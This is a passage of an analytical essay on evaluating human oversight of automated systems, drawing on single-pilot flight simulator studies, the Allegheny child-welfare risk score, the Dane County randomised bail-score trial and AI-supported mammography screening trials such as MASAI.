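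Records also don't explain why a crew did something. An earlier study of more than 10 million arrivals at 32 US airports found that only 12.4% fully followed the published route and altitudes. Some of the other crews may have made their flights safer by deviating to avoid storms, and some may have flown imprecisely. Holbrook and colleagues concluded that analysts need the pilots' own accounts to tell these cases apart. They also found that existing classifications of pilots' behavior tend to confuse good actions with good outcomes. Under such a classification, a crew that took a foolish risk and landed safely would count as evidence that pilots make flying safer.

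### Taking a pilot out of a Boeing 737

Another way to measure what pilots contribute is to remove one, as NASA and the FAA did in a full-motion Boeing 737-800 simulator in Oklahoma City. The researchers, who included Timothy Etherington, Lynda Kramer, Randall Bailey and Kellie Kennedy, recruited 36 pilots from five airlines and paired them by airline into 18 crews. Over two days, the crews flew a route from Denver to Albuquerque under normal conditions and with six different failures. A live air traffic controller and other radio traffic kept the workload realistic.

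For each failure, six crews flew with both pilots. In another six runs, the captain sat in the cockpit wearing equipment that blocked sight and sound, and rejoined the first officer two minutes after the failure or after a call for help. In the last six, one pilot flew alone. The researchers measured how quickly and accurately pilots used checklists, how well they controlled the aircraft and where they chose to land. Pilots also rated their workload and the safety of each flight.

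Three of the six failures show how much the effect of crew size varied. A hydraulic leak could disconnect one autopilot but left a second available. A broken drive shaft cut off one of the two electrical generators, and the other could not carry the whole load. The hardest failure was the loss of both generators at night in bad weather, which left the pilots with no autopilot and about 30 minutes of battery power for their main instruments.

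| Failure and measure | Two pilots | One resting, then recalled | One pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic leak: average time to start the right checklist | 0.9 min | about 3 min | about 3 min |
| Drive shaft: ran the critical checklist before landing | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Drive shaft: lost cabin pressure | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Both generators: chose an airport other than Denver | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
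| Both generators: ran off the side of the runway | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

In the hydraulic case, most of the delay for the resting crews came from the two-minute wait the researchers imposed. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, by Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, describes two lone pilots who lost track of what the aircraft was doing while they worked on the fault. One selected the wrong autopilot mode, and the aircraft dropped almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds. The other spent nearly ten minutes on checklists with the autopilot off while the aircraft descended 12,000 feet. Air traffic control had cleared that descent, but the pilot had not deliberately started it. Even so, all 18 flights landed safely at Albuquerque.

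The drive shaft results favour two pilots less clearly. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*, by Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, reports that four of the six lone pilots and two of the six two-pilot crews never ran the critical checklist, which protects the generator from further damage and the engine from a possible fire. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance. One lone pilot was too busy to run any checklist. None of the three lone pilots who lost cabin pressure put on an oxygen mask.

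In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure*, Etherington, Kramer and colleagues report that after losing both generators, all six lone pilots quickly headed back to Denver without asking about better weather nearby. Clouds there were only 500 feet above the ground, compared with 10,000 feet at Grand Junction, where half of the two-pilot crews went. One lone pilot landed at 200 knots, about 60 knots too fast, without extending the flaps. That aircraft ran off the side of the runway, as did one flown by a crew whose captain had been resting. Both got back onto the runway before stopping.

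Those landings complicate the main NASA report's finding, quoted in *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018), that every crew completed "a safe landing". If this means that nobody crashed, an evaluator who counted only crashes would conclude that the second pilot was redundant. But six lone pilots are far too few to support that conclusion, because even if none of them crashed, the true probability of a crash could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. The speeds, runway excursions and missed checklists give more information because they show how much safety margin was left.

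The pilots thought the margin was too small. According to Werfelman, they rated even normal flights with one pilot "unacceptable", but rated normal flights with a resting colleague close to completely acceptable. When there were failures, they generally considered both reduced crews unacceptable. Lone pilots had a significantly higher workload across the failures. The safety ratings may be biased, because the pilots knew which arrangement they were judging and airlines could use reduced crews to employ fewer pilots. Some pilots saw a benefit in letting a colleague rest, because it could reduce fatigue.

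A second pilot did not help with everything. After the loss of both generators, 17 of the 18 crews lost cabin pressure, and the exception was a pilot flying alone. None of the crews understood how to restore the pressure. Two people with the same training can have the same gap in their knowledge, which makes them less useful as a check on each other.

The cockpit was also designed for two people. Etherington and colleagues expect that electronic checklists and the better alerting systems of newer aircraft would have made this emergency much easier. They studied the effect of removing a pilot from an existing 737, so their results can't show how well one pilot would do in a cockpit built for one.

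### Resting during cruise in an Airbus A350

Manufacturers have proposed a smaller step in Europe, called "extended minimum-crew operations". One pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other slept, for roughly two to two and a half hours at a time, so long flights could carry fewer pilots. Manufacturers argue that existing cockpits are automated enough to make this possible with new aircraft systems, procedures and training.

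Flying with one pilot would save airlines money on salaries and leave them fewer people to find and train. *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2021), a paper from Britain's Aerospace Technology Institute (ATI), adds that work on single-pilot cockpits would lead to technology useful for aircraft with any number of crew.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to study the proposal. In September 2024 they tested crews over nine days in an A350 simulator in Munich. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes two scenarios that both forced the flying pilot to end the rest period early.

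In the first, a passenger on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires fell ill and gradually got worse. The procedures did not specify when this justified waking the captain, so the pilot had to judge. In the second, a hydraulic problem led to a double hydraulic failure, which generated a long list of actions. In both, the researchers set the weather and the aircraft's position to make it difficult to choose an airport.

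The captain left the simulator at the start of each rest period and waited in a briefing room or coffee bar. About two minutes after the call for help, a researcher brought the captain back. To represent sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows sleep, the researchers did not let the captain act or join in decisions for 15 minutes from the call. They used video, simulator data and questionnaires to assess workload, awareness of the situation and decision-making.

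*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) reports that most crews struggled to follow the 15-minute rule. Several pilots called a fixed recovery time artificial and thought it especially unrealistic to expect a captain to sit in the cockpit during an emergency without taking part. In an emergency, a captain could therefore break the rule and make decisions while half-awake. The trials also suggested that pilots should discuss possible diversion airports and their weather before one of them goes to rest.

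In a separate experiment in an A320 simulator, crews found it hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest. Sleep inertia had no visible effect on their performance, although earlier research suggests it can last up to 35 minutes.

These trials are more useful for finding problems than for measuring them. The A350 crews knew something would interrupt the rest period, and the captains didn't sleep. In every run, one pilot was away when the trouble began, so the researchers couldn't compare the results with runs in which two pilots handled the same events from the start. Rutten and colleagues say the sample was too small to estimate how likely any hazard is.

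### EASA's decision

In June 2025 the project concluded that, with current cockpits, safety equivalent to that of two pilots "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". Gilbert's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* presents this as a finding about single-pilot flight in general, but in EASA's own wording it applies to the more modest proposal, with a second pilot resting on board. Those who wanted the change had to show that it would be as safe, and the evidence fell short. The researchers did not show that it would be more dangerous.

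EASA lists five areas of concern: detecting an incapacitated pilot, fatigue and drowsiness, sleep inertia, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and physiological needs such as toilet breaks. The manufacturers had not given Rutten and colleagues details of the systems meant to help pilots hand over to each other, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work.

*Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US accident data on pilot incapacitation from 1980 to 1989. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft each time. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases, all with one pilot, and 32 deaths. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a lone pilot who felt faint and recovered might never have appeared in accident data. The aircraft were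 also different. Still, a second pilot is plainly valuable when the first is incapacitated.

Milder problems seem to be much more common. In a survey for the same project, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, a figure that probably includes severe tiredness. A lone pilot would have no colleague to notice such problems, and sensors are not yet good enough to detect them.

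European rules still require two pilots on commercial flights with more than nine passenger seats. In its 2025 safety plan, EASA redirected its rulemaking to advanced cockpit technology for two-pilot crews. It may reconsider smaller crews later if a "smart cockpit" that monitors pilots and reduces their workload proves beneficial in normal two-pilot flying.

That order is cautious, but it could recreate the problem with Tesla's supervised mileage. If a smart cockpit fails to detect that one pilot is falling asleep, the other pilot will usually deal with it, and the flight will still count in the system's favor. EASA could avoid this by requiring airlines to run the monitoring systems silently at first and compare their alerts with what the pilots noticed in each other. At two cases per 1,000 hours, a million flight hours would give about 2,000 cases for testing the sensors. Pilots would miss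 some cases too, so simulator tests with deliberately tired pilots would still be useful.

### From two pilots to one, and from one to none

The ATI paper quotes Thomas Edwards, then a NASA director, asking whether one pilot is "a logical stepping stone on the way to zero pilots". The step from two pilots to one is a poor guide to the risk of going from one to zero, whatever its merits as an engineering plan.

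Suppose an aircraft has 1,000 faults that would each cause a crash unless a pilot intervenes, and that each pilot independently catches 90% of them. There would be 10 crashes with two pilots, 100 with one, and 1,000 with none. Removing the first pilot therefore adds 90 crashes, and removing the second adds another 900. If the two pilots tend to miss the same faults, as with cabin pressure in the NASA study, removing the first adds fewer than 90. A finding that one pilot does almost as well as two could therefore reflect either excellent automation or an excellent remaining pilot.

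Other parts of the evidence make pilotless flight look worse than it might be. Four of EASA's five concerns arise only because a pilot on board can fall ill, get tired, wake up groggy or need the toilet. These are reasons to keep a second pilot, but they would not apply to a plane with no pilots.

The simulator runs give more direct evidence about the machine, through what the remaining pilot had to do. After both generators failed, the 737 had no autopilot, so a pilot had to fly it by hand until it landed. In the hydraulic failure, one autopilot still worked, but if the other had been flying, a pilot had to switch on the working one.

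## Risk scores for child-welfare screeners and judges

Some US courts and child-protection agencies give their staff a risk score, a number that a statistical model calculates from past records, and leave the decision to a human. To work out what the score and the human each contribute, an evaluator needs to know which decisions were mistakes, but some kinds of mistake leave no evidence. NASA could put crews of one and two pilots through the same generator failure, but a court can't both release and detain the same person to find out which decision was right.

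### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a judge decides whether to release four people before their trials, with a score that recommends release or detention for each.

| Person | Score recommends | Judge decides | Returns to court? | Who was right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Release | Release | Yes | Both |
| B | Detention | Release | Yes | The judge |
| C | Release | Detention | Unknown | Unknown |
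| D | Detention | Detention | Unknown | Unknown |

Nobody will find out whether C and D would have returned if released. This is called the selective-labels problem because the decision selects which cases get an outcome, or "label". D doesn't affect a comparison of the judge and the score, because they would share any mistake, but C does. The judge corrected a bad recommendation if C would have fled, but detained C unnecessarily, against a correct score, if C would have returned.

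Released people with the same criminal record as C may not show how C would have behaved, because the judge may have detained C for something said in court that no database contains. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such factors leads to misleading evaluations of a score. Recent theory has not removed this problem. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), the evaluator gets a range of possible answers when the decision-maker has information that the algorithm lacks. To narrow that range to a single answer, the evaluator must assume that the recorded facts account for which outcomes are missing.

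The problem also affects child protection. An agency usually learns whether a child needed to be removed from home only if it investigates, as *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) assumes in its simulations of a child-abuse hotline. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), D'Amour describes the general difficulty that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process the system is supposed to improve.

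### A faulty score in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate, or "screen in." Since August 2016 the screeners have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, whose first version combined two models. One predicted whether the county would place a child in foster care within two years if it investigated, and the other whether someone would report the child again within two years if it didn't. Each model gave a score from 1 to 20, and the screener saw the highest score for any child in the report. A foster-care score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory screen-in" flag, though a supervisor could still approve a decision not to investigate.

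After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had been wrongly returning zeros, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault as a natural experiment, comparing the score each screener saw with the score the models produced from the corrected data. Their data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

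The tool clearly changed which reports the screeners investigated. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, probably because staffing limited the number of investigations. But among families whose corrected score would have triggered the mandatory flag, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The screeners did not simply follow the score. They screened in 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory flag, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% when the corrected score was higher and around 30% when it was not. Investigators later seemed to agree, opening a case for more than half of the investigated families in the first group, compared with 15% in the second.

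### Is a technical fault a fair test?

The fault was a useful test because it gave screeners wrong scores in real abuse cases. No agency could ethically do this on purpose, and screeners may behave differently when they handle invented calls in a laboratory.

But the result for underestimated risk is weaker than it looks. Among families with the same displayed score, those with a higher corrected score tended to have more worrying records, so a screener who ignored the score and read the records would also have investigated those families more often. The result shows that the screeners used other information, which is valuable, but not that they noticed anything wrong with the score.

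The results for overestimated risk are weaker. Screeners investigated 57% of the families that the fault had wrongly flagged, so they overrode at most 43% of the false flags, compared with 34% of all flags, right or wrong. Among lower scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no strong sign that screeners discounted overestimates. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a later regression analysis by the same researchers, found that screeners overrode wrong recommendations appropriately in most cases. It also found slight automation bias, a tendency to follow a machine against the evidence, when a supervisor had to approve the override.

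The fault was also unusually easy for a human to work around. Screeners could still read the correct records in the county's database. They had learned the job before the score existed, and might have been less careful if they had always had one. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes a further protection. The caseworker made a recommendation before running the tool, and a supervisor then saw the score and made the final decision, so the caseworker acted more as a separate source of advice than as a monitor of the tool.

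De-Arteaga and colleagues used the corrected score as their standard, so their study cannot test what screeners do when the inputs are right but the score is still wrong about the family, which is probably the more common kind of error. If the score alone had determined the decision, every wrong flag would have led to an investigation. But an automatic check for missing records might have caught this fault more reliably than the screeners did. The study is a good reason not to remove the screeners without such a check, but it provides much less evidence about whether they improve on a score that works as intended.

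### Racial disparity with and without the screeners

Cheng and colleagues examined what would have happened if Allegheny County had let the score alone decide which children to investigate. They assumed that the county would have investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and no others, and compared the results with the workers' actual decisions between 2016 and 2018. Their original study found that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points with the score alone, compared with 9 points under the workers' decisions.

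In April 2022, just before the researchers were due to present the study, the county told them that their data contained errors and sent a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated all the calculations:

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
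|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main finding held, but part of the difference comes from the assumed cut-off. Following the score alone would have meant investigating about 59% of these children, while the workers investigated 47%, and the county may not have had the staff for the extra cases. A stricter cut-off would narrow the gap. Among children with the mandatory flag, who made up 27% of the total, the gap is 11.7 points. Interpolating between these two cut-offs suggests a gap of 15 or 16 points if the score had been used to select as many children as the workers did, which is still about twice the workers' gap.

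The study's title says that workers reduce disparities in algorithmic decisions, which is true when their decisions are compared with a hypothetical automatic policy. The gap changed little from the workers' own earlier decisions, going from 7.8 points before they had the tool to 7.1 points after. Fogliato and colleagues also found that the tool's introduction had no significant effect on disparities. Rittenhouse (2026), however, concludes that the same introduction reduced disparities between Black and white children both in screening and in removals from home. These studies disagree about how the tool affected workers' decisions, but they don't contradict the finding that automating the decision would probably have widened the gap.

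The workers told Cheng and colleagues that they considered everything they knew about a report and made allowances for the tool's limitations, which may explain the difference. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study, describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for evidence of drug abuse. A prison term ten years earlier, the worker said, "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The model counted old criminal records, so discounting them could reduce the gap even if the worker was not thinking about race.

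A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a difference in need or risk could justify a difference in investigation rates. An evaluator needs outcomes to know whether workers were right to depart from the score, but selective labels leave some of those outcomes unobserved. The original study found that the score alone would have been accurate for 51.0% of children, compared with 46.5% for workers using it. The corrected data reversed the order, with 48.4% for the score and 50.4% for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any clear conclusion about which was more accurate. They also note that workers weren't trying to predict the same things as the models, so the models' targets are a poor test of the workers' judgment.

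The Allegheny evidence therefore supports a prediction about who would be investigated if decisions were based on the score alone, but not about whether children would be safer.

### Randomising what the judge sees

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, offers a way to avoid part of this problem. After an arrest there, a court official (called a judge by the researchers) decides whether to require cash bail or release the arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no payment. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula turns these estimates into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond.

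From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the researchers showed the judge the PSA in a random half of hearings, and the judge made every decision. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, around 40% of the cases in the trial. These data include the human-alone and human-with-AI conditions but not the machine-alone condition, although the PSA's recommendation is known for every case.

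The comparison of the judge with and without the PSA relies on these assumptions:

- Chance determines who is in which group, and every case has some probability of being in either. In Dane County, the probability was one half.
- The PSA affects a person's later behavior only through the judge's decision. This would fail if, for example, the judge told people their scores and the news itself changed what they did.
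- Seeing the PSA in one case doesn't change the judge's decision in another.

Randomisation guarantees the first assumption. The last is the most doubtful, because a judge who sees the recommendations in half of all cases may learn to anticipate them in the other half, which would make the two groups look more alike than they should. The researchers used only first arrests to make such spillovers less likely. They did not have to assume that their data contained everything the judge knew, the assumption that causes the most trouble elsewhere.

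The framework counts two kinds of error. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then commits a new crime. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have committed one on a signature bond. If a false positive is c times as bad as a false negative, the overall cost of a set of decisions is

R = FN + c × FP

where FN and FP are the shares of all cases with each error. FN is visible in the data, but FP isn't. Randomisation helps because the two groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each such person either gets a signature bond, a true negative (TN), or gets unnecessary cash bail. If the judge gives signature bonds to 3 more of these people per 100 cases when the PSA is available, then 3 fewer must be getting unnecessary bail. Therefore

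R(with PSA) − R(without PSA) = (FN₁ − FN₀) − c × (TN₁ − TN₀)

where 1 marks the group with the PSA and 0 the group without. Everything on the right-hand side is visible. The researchers still can't say how many mistakes the judge makes in total, only how much the PSA changes the number.

The judge agreed with the recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing it and in 75% after seeing it. Seeing the recommendation made no statistically significant difference to false negatives, false positives or the two combined.

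### Bounding a judge-free system

For the machine alone, the missing information can only be bounded, meaning that the data give a best and a worst case. (In medicine, a later test can often establish the diagnosis, so researchers can score the machine's own answers directly.) Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, give the number of cases in each combination of judge and PSA. In the group where the judge did not see the PSA, they were:

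| | PSA: signature bond | PSA: cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Judge: cash bail | 89 | 149 |

In the 659 cases where the judge and the PSA agree, replacing the judge with the PSA changes nothing. In the 195 cases where the judge released the defendant against the PSA's recommendation, the data show who committed a new crime. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 did and 135 didn't. The PSA would have avoided the judge's 60 false negatives but imposed unnecessary bail on 135 people. If both errors are equally bad, the PSA does worse than the judge by 75 errors in these cases.

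In the other 89 cases, the judge required cash bail and the PSA would not have. Nobody knows how these people would have behaved on a signature bond. The PSA would have avoided 89 false positives if none of them had committed a crime, and added 89 false negatives if all of them had. Across all cases, the PSA alone would have made anywhere from 14 fewer errors than the judge to 164 more.

The answer depends on c, the relative cost of unnecessary bail. In the example, the difference is 46c − 60 in the best case for the PSA. This is above zero when c is greater than about 1.3, so the judge is then better whatever the 89 people would have done. In the worst case for the PSA, the difference is 135c + 29, which is always above zero. We therefore could never conclude from these numbers that the PSA was better, even if c were zero, because all 89 people might have committed new crimes.

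Data from the other half of the trial narrow the range. The judge required cash bail against the PSA's advice in 9.4% of all cases without seeing the PSA and 7.4% after seeing it. Since the two groups are alike, researchers can use the outcomes of the extra people released in one group to learn about similar people in the other. Ben-Michael and colleagues combine the groups and account for recorded characteristics and sampling error.

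### The cost of unnecessary bail

With the real data, the PSA alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge, with no significant difference in false negatives. When the outcome is any new crime, the judge is clearly preferable if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. In the earlier version of the analysis, the threshold is 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crimes. Below these thresholds, it is unclear from the data which is better. The PSA is not clearly preferable at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

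Ben-Michael and colleagues summarise this as showing that PSA-alone decisions are less accurate than human ones. That is a little too strong for new crimes in general, because the judge's overall advantage is not statistically significant when a new crime and an unnecessary bail decision count as equally bad. The results also give no clear answer for people who think the new crime is worse, as many do. For violent crime, the judge's decisions are better unless a violent crime is at least roughly three times as bad as unnecessary bail, and many people would say it is. The results are firmer for non-white people, for whom the PSA alone would have made significantly more errors in total. For white people and for women, the preferred system depends on what the missing outcomes would have been.

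These errors also don't exactly match wrongful detentions and wrongful releases, because some people who receive cash bail pay it and go home, and some with signature bonds stay in jail for other reasons. The framework counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if the person would pay the bail and commit the crime anyway. In the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024), Griffin, Danser and colleagues estimate that bail would change the behavior of only about 5% of people arrested, which suggests that such cases are common.

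That estimate may also explain why showing the PSA had no measurable benefit. In the full trial, 28% of people whose judge had the PSA committed a new crime, compared with 27% of the others. Griffin and colleagues suggest that the PSA was poor at distinguishing high-risk from low-risk people and that bail did little to deter them. Neither problem would go away if the PSA made the decisions. Before these results were available, the county planned to provide the PSA for all eligible people in custody from January 2020, according to a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

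The framework can evaluate any rule that an analyst can apply to the recorded cases, including one that did not exist during the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the PSA's inputs to an old language model, Llama 3, and asked it to choose between bail and a signature bond. It would have imposed unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge in every group they examined, so it was neither more lenient nor more accurate. A current model might do better, and analysts could test one on the same data without a new trial. But a model given only the PSA's inputs would still not have the information the judge hears in court.

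### When showing the score helped

The Dane County result may not carry over to other scores or decision-makers. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, point out that an earlier study of the interim data evaluated only one judge. Their Colorado trial involved hundreds of child-protection workers and a score similar to Allegheny's. Teams of about five decided which reports to investigate and could consult the score for a random selection of the trial's 4,681 reports.

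Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which can show an injury whether or not the agency investigated the family. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer injury-related hospital admissions. The teams investigated the same share of reports as before, so the improvement seems to have come from choosing different families to investigate.

This result does not necessarily support letting the score choose which children to investigate, because the teams with the score did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. Judging by their notes, the score seems to have drawn their attention to the family's history and led them to discuss what had changed since. The score also predicts how much danger a child is in, while a worker can consider whether an investigation would help. For example, a child may be at high risk in a family that the agency already knows well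 and can do little more for.

The law and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the score decided alone, so Grimon and Mills also had to use bounds. They found that workers with the score probably did better than the score would have done alone, both at protecting children and at avoiding unequal scrutiny of Hispanic and low-income families. They then tested a smaller change, forcing workers to investigate every child above a certain score, and found that it probably would have made decisions worse too.

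## Medical trials that remove the doctor, the second reader or the machine

In medicine, unlike in bail hearings, a biopsy or a few years of follow-up usually shows who was ill. Researchers can therefore change who reads an image or makes a diagnosis and count how many cases each arrangement finds. Most of these trials remove only part of the human contribution, so few measure the machine alone.

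### One reader instead of two

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested whether AI could make most of the second readings unnecessary at four screening sites in Sweden. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the new arrangement worked:

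1. An AI system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists always saw the score. For scores of 8 and above, they looked at the images first without help and then with the AI's marks on suspicious areas.
4. The system flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false.

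A radiologist made the final decision on every recall. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

The trial randomised 105,934 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results, including interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round.

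| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading with AI. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, 1.5% of each group had a false alarm.

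The drop in interval cancers is less certain than the rise in cancers found. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93), but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rise of up to 20%, so the trial supports the claim that the new arrangement is not much worse on this measure, but doesn't establish that it is better.

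For every 1,000 women screened, screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have shown up within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, and others might never have harmed the woman. MASAI didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, so it is unclear how much of the extra detection is a benefit.

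MASAI shows that this arrangement as a whole found more cancers than two radiologists did. It can't show how much of the gain came from the AI and how much from the radiologists, because several things changed at once. Most examinations had one radiologist instead of two, and that radiologist also had a risk score, marks on the riskier images and a rule about the top 1%. The trial would have needed more groups, such as one radiologist without AI and AI without a radiologist, to separate these effects.

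Lång and colleagues also meant the AI to change how the radiologists read the images. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images, knowing cancer was rare among them, and to miss fewer cancers on images they knew were high-risk. Part of the result may come from these changes, which wouldn't happen if the AI worked alone.

### What the risk score would have done by itself

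The interim report does give some evidence about the machine, because it breaks down the cancers in the AI group by score:

| Score | Examinations | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 |

Another 306 examinations got no score. The AI was clearly good at sorting, since it put 85% of the cancers in its top category, but deciding whom to recall is a different task. Recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have given up to 2,667 healthy women (6.7% of the group) a false alarm, compared with 617 (1.5%) when radiologists decided. It would also have missed 36 cancers that the radiologists found.

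If the clinic had used a stricter rule and recalled only the 490 women with the highest scores, it would have had fewer false alarms than it actually did, but it would have been sure of finding only 136 of the 244 cancers.

The radiologists therefore contributed mainly by rejecting false alarms among the high-risk images, where they cleared 2,459 of the 2,875 women, perhaps a few of them wrongly. The selective-labels problem applies here too, but it is milder because a missed cancer often shows up later as an interval cancer.

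Transpara's score was meant for triage, so these rules are a harsh test of AI reading in general. An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used another AI system as a reader. Two radiologists and the AI read the mammograms of more than 55,500 women in Stockholm. According to Medical Xpress (2023), the two radiologists found 250 cancers, the AI alone found 246, one radiologist with AI found 261, and all three together found 269.

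If the three together found every cancer that any of them would have found, these totals also give the overlap. The radiologists and the AI would both have found 227 of the cancers. The radiologists would have found another 23 that the AI missed, and the AI would have found 19 that they missed. Using the AI in place of the two radiologists would find four fewer cancers overall, and some of the women who benefit would be different.

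In this study, "AI alone" means that the AI replaced the people who looked for suspicious images. When it flagged an examination, radiologists still discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman. The MASAI scores suggest that a machine alone would have the most trouble with that decision.

### Images that no human reads

If radiologists are most useful on high-risk images, a clinic could let the AI clear the low-risk ones alone. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a new Norwegian study of this idea by Moshina and colleagues. An AI system scored 30,724 past screening examinations done with tomosynthesis, a layered form of mammography. If radiologists had read only the examinations it rated high-risk, they would have had about 70% less reading to do, and screening would have missed 2.7% of the cancers it actually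 found.

MASAI suggests almost the same trade-off. A single radiologist found six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7. Leaving these women's images to the AI would have cut the remaining reading by about two thirds and missed at most six of the 244 cancers, or 2.5%. The agreement is encouraging because the two studies took place in different countries and used different kinds of image.

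Neither study left any woman's images unread, though. In Norway, radiologists had already read them all, and the researchers worked out afterwards what would have happened if some had gone unread. In MASAI, the radiologist knew that the AI had given the image a low score, which could have made cancers easier to overlook. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British readers read 60 examinations with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without its help and 39% with it. A radiologist who hadn't seen the AI's score might therefore have found more than six cancers in MASAI.

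The six may also include cancers that no image reader deserves credit for. Among women with scores of 1 to 9, about a quarter of recalls happened because the woman reported a symptom, such as a lump. An AI system given only the mammogram doesn't have that information. A clinic that stopped reading low-risk images would still need somebody to act on symptoms.

Software improvements could make it safer to replace a reader with AI, but add little to AI's ability to catch cancers that readers miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The share of screen-detected cancers given the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers with that score, which radiologists had not found, stayed at about 45%. The update mostly made the AI better at finding cancers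 that people were already finding.

Results from past images can also change when a system goes into a live clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Researchers followed the women for 39 months, so the test counted many cancers that were hard or impossible to see at the time. The AI caught 54.1% of the cancers counted, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and had slightly more false alarms. The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it influence care. The new images differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the system's alarm thresholds.

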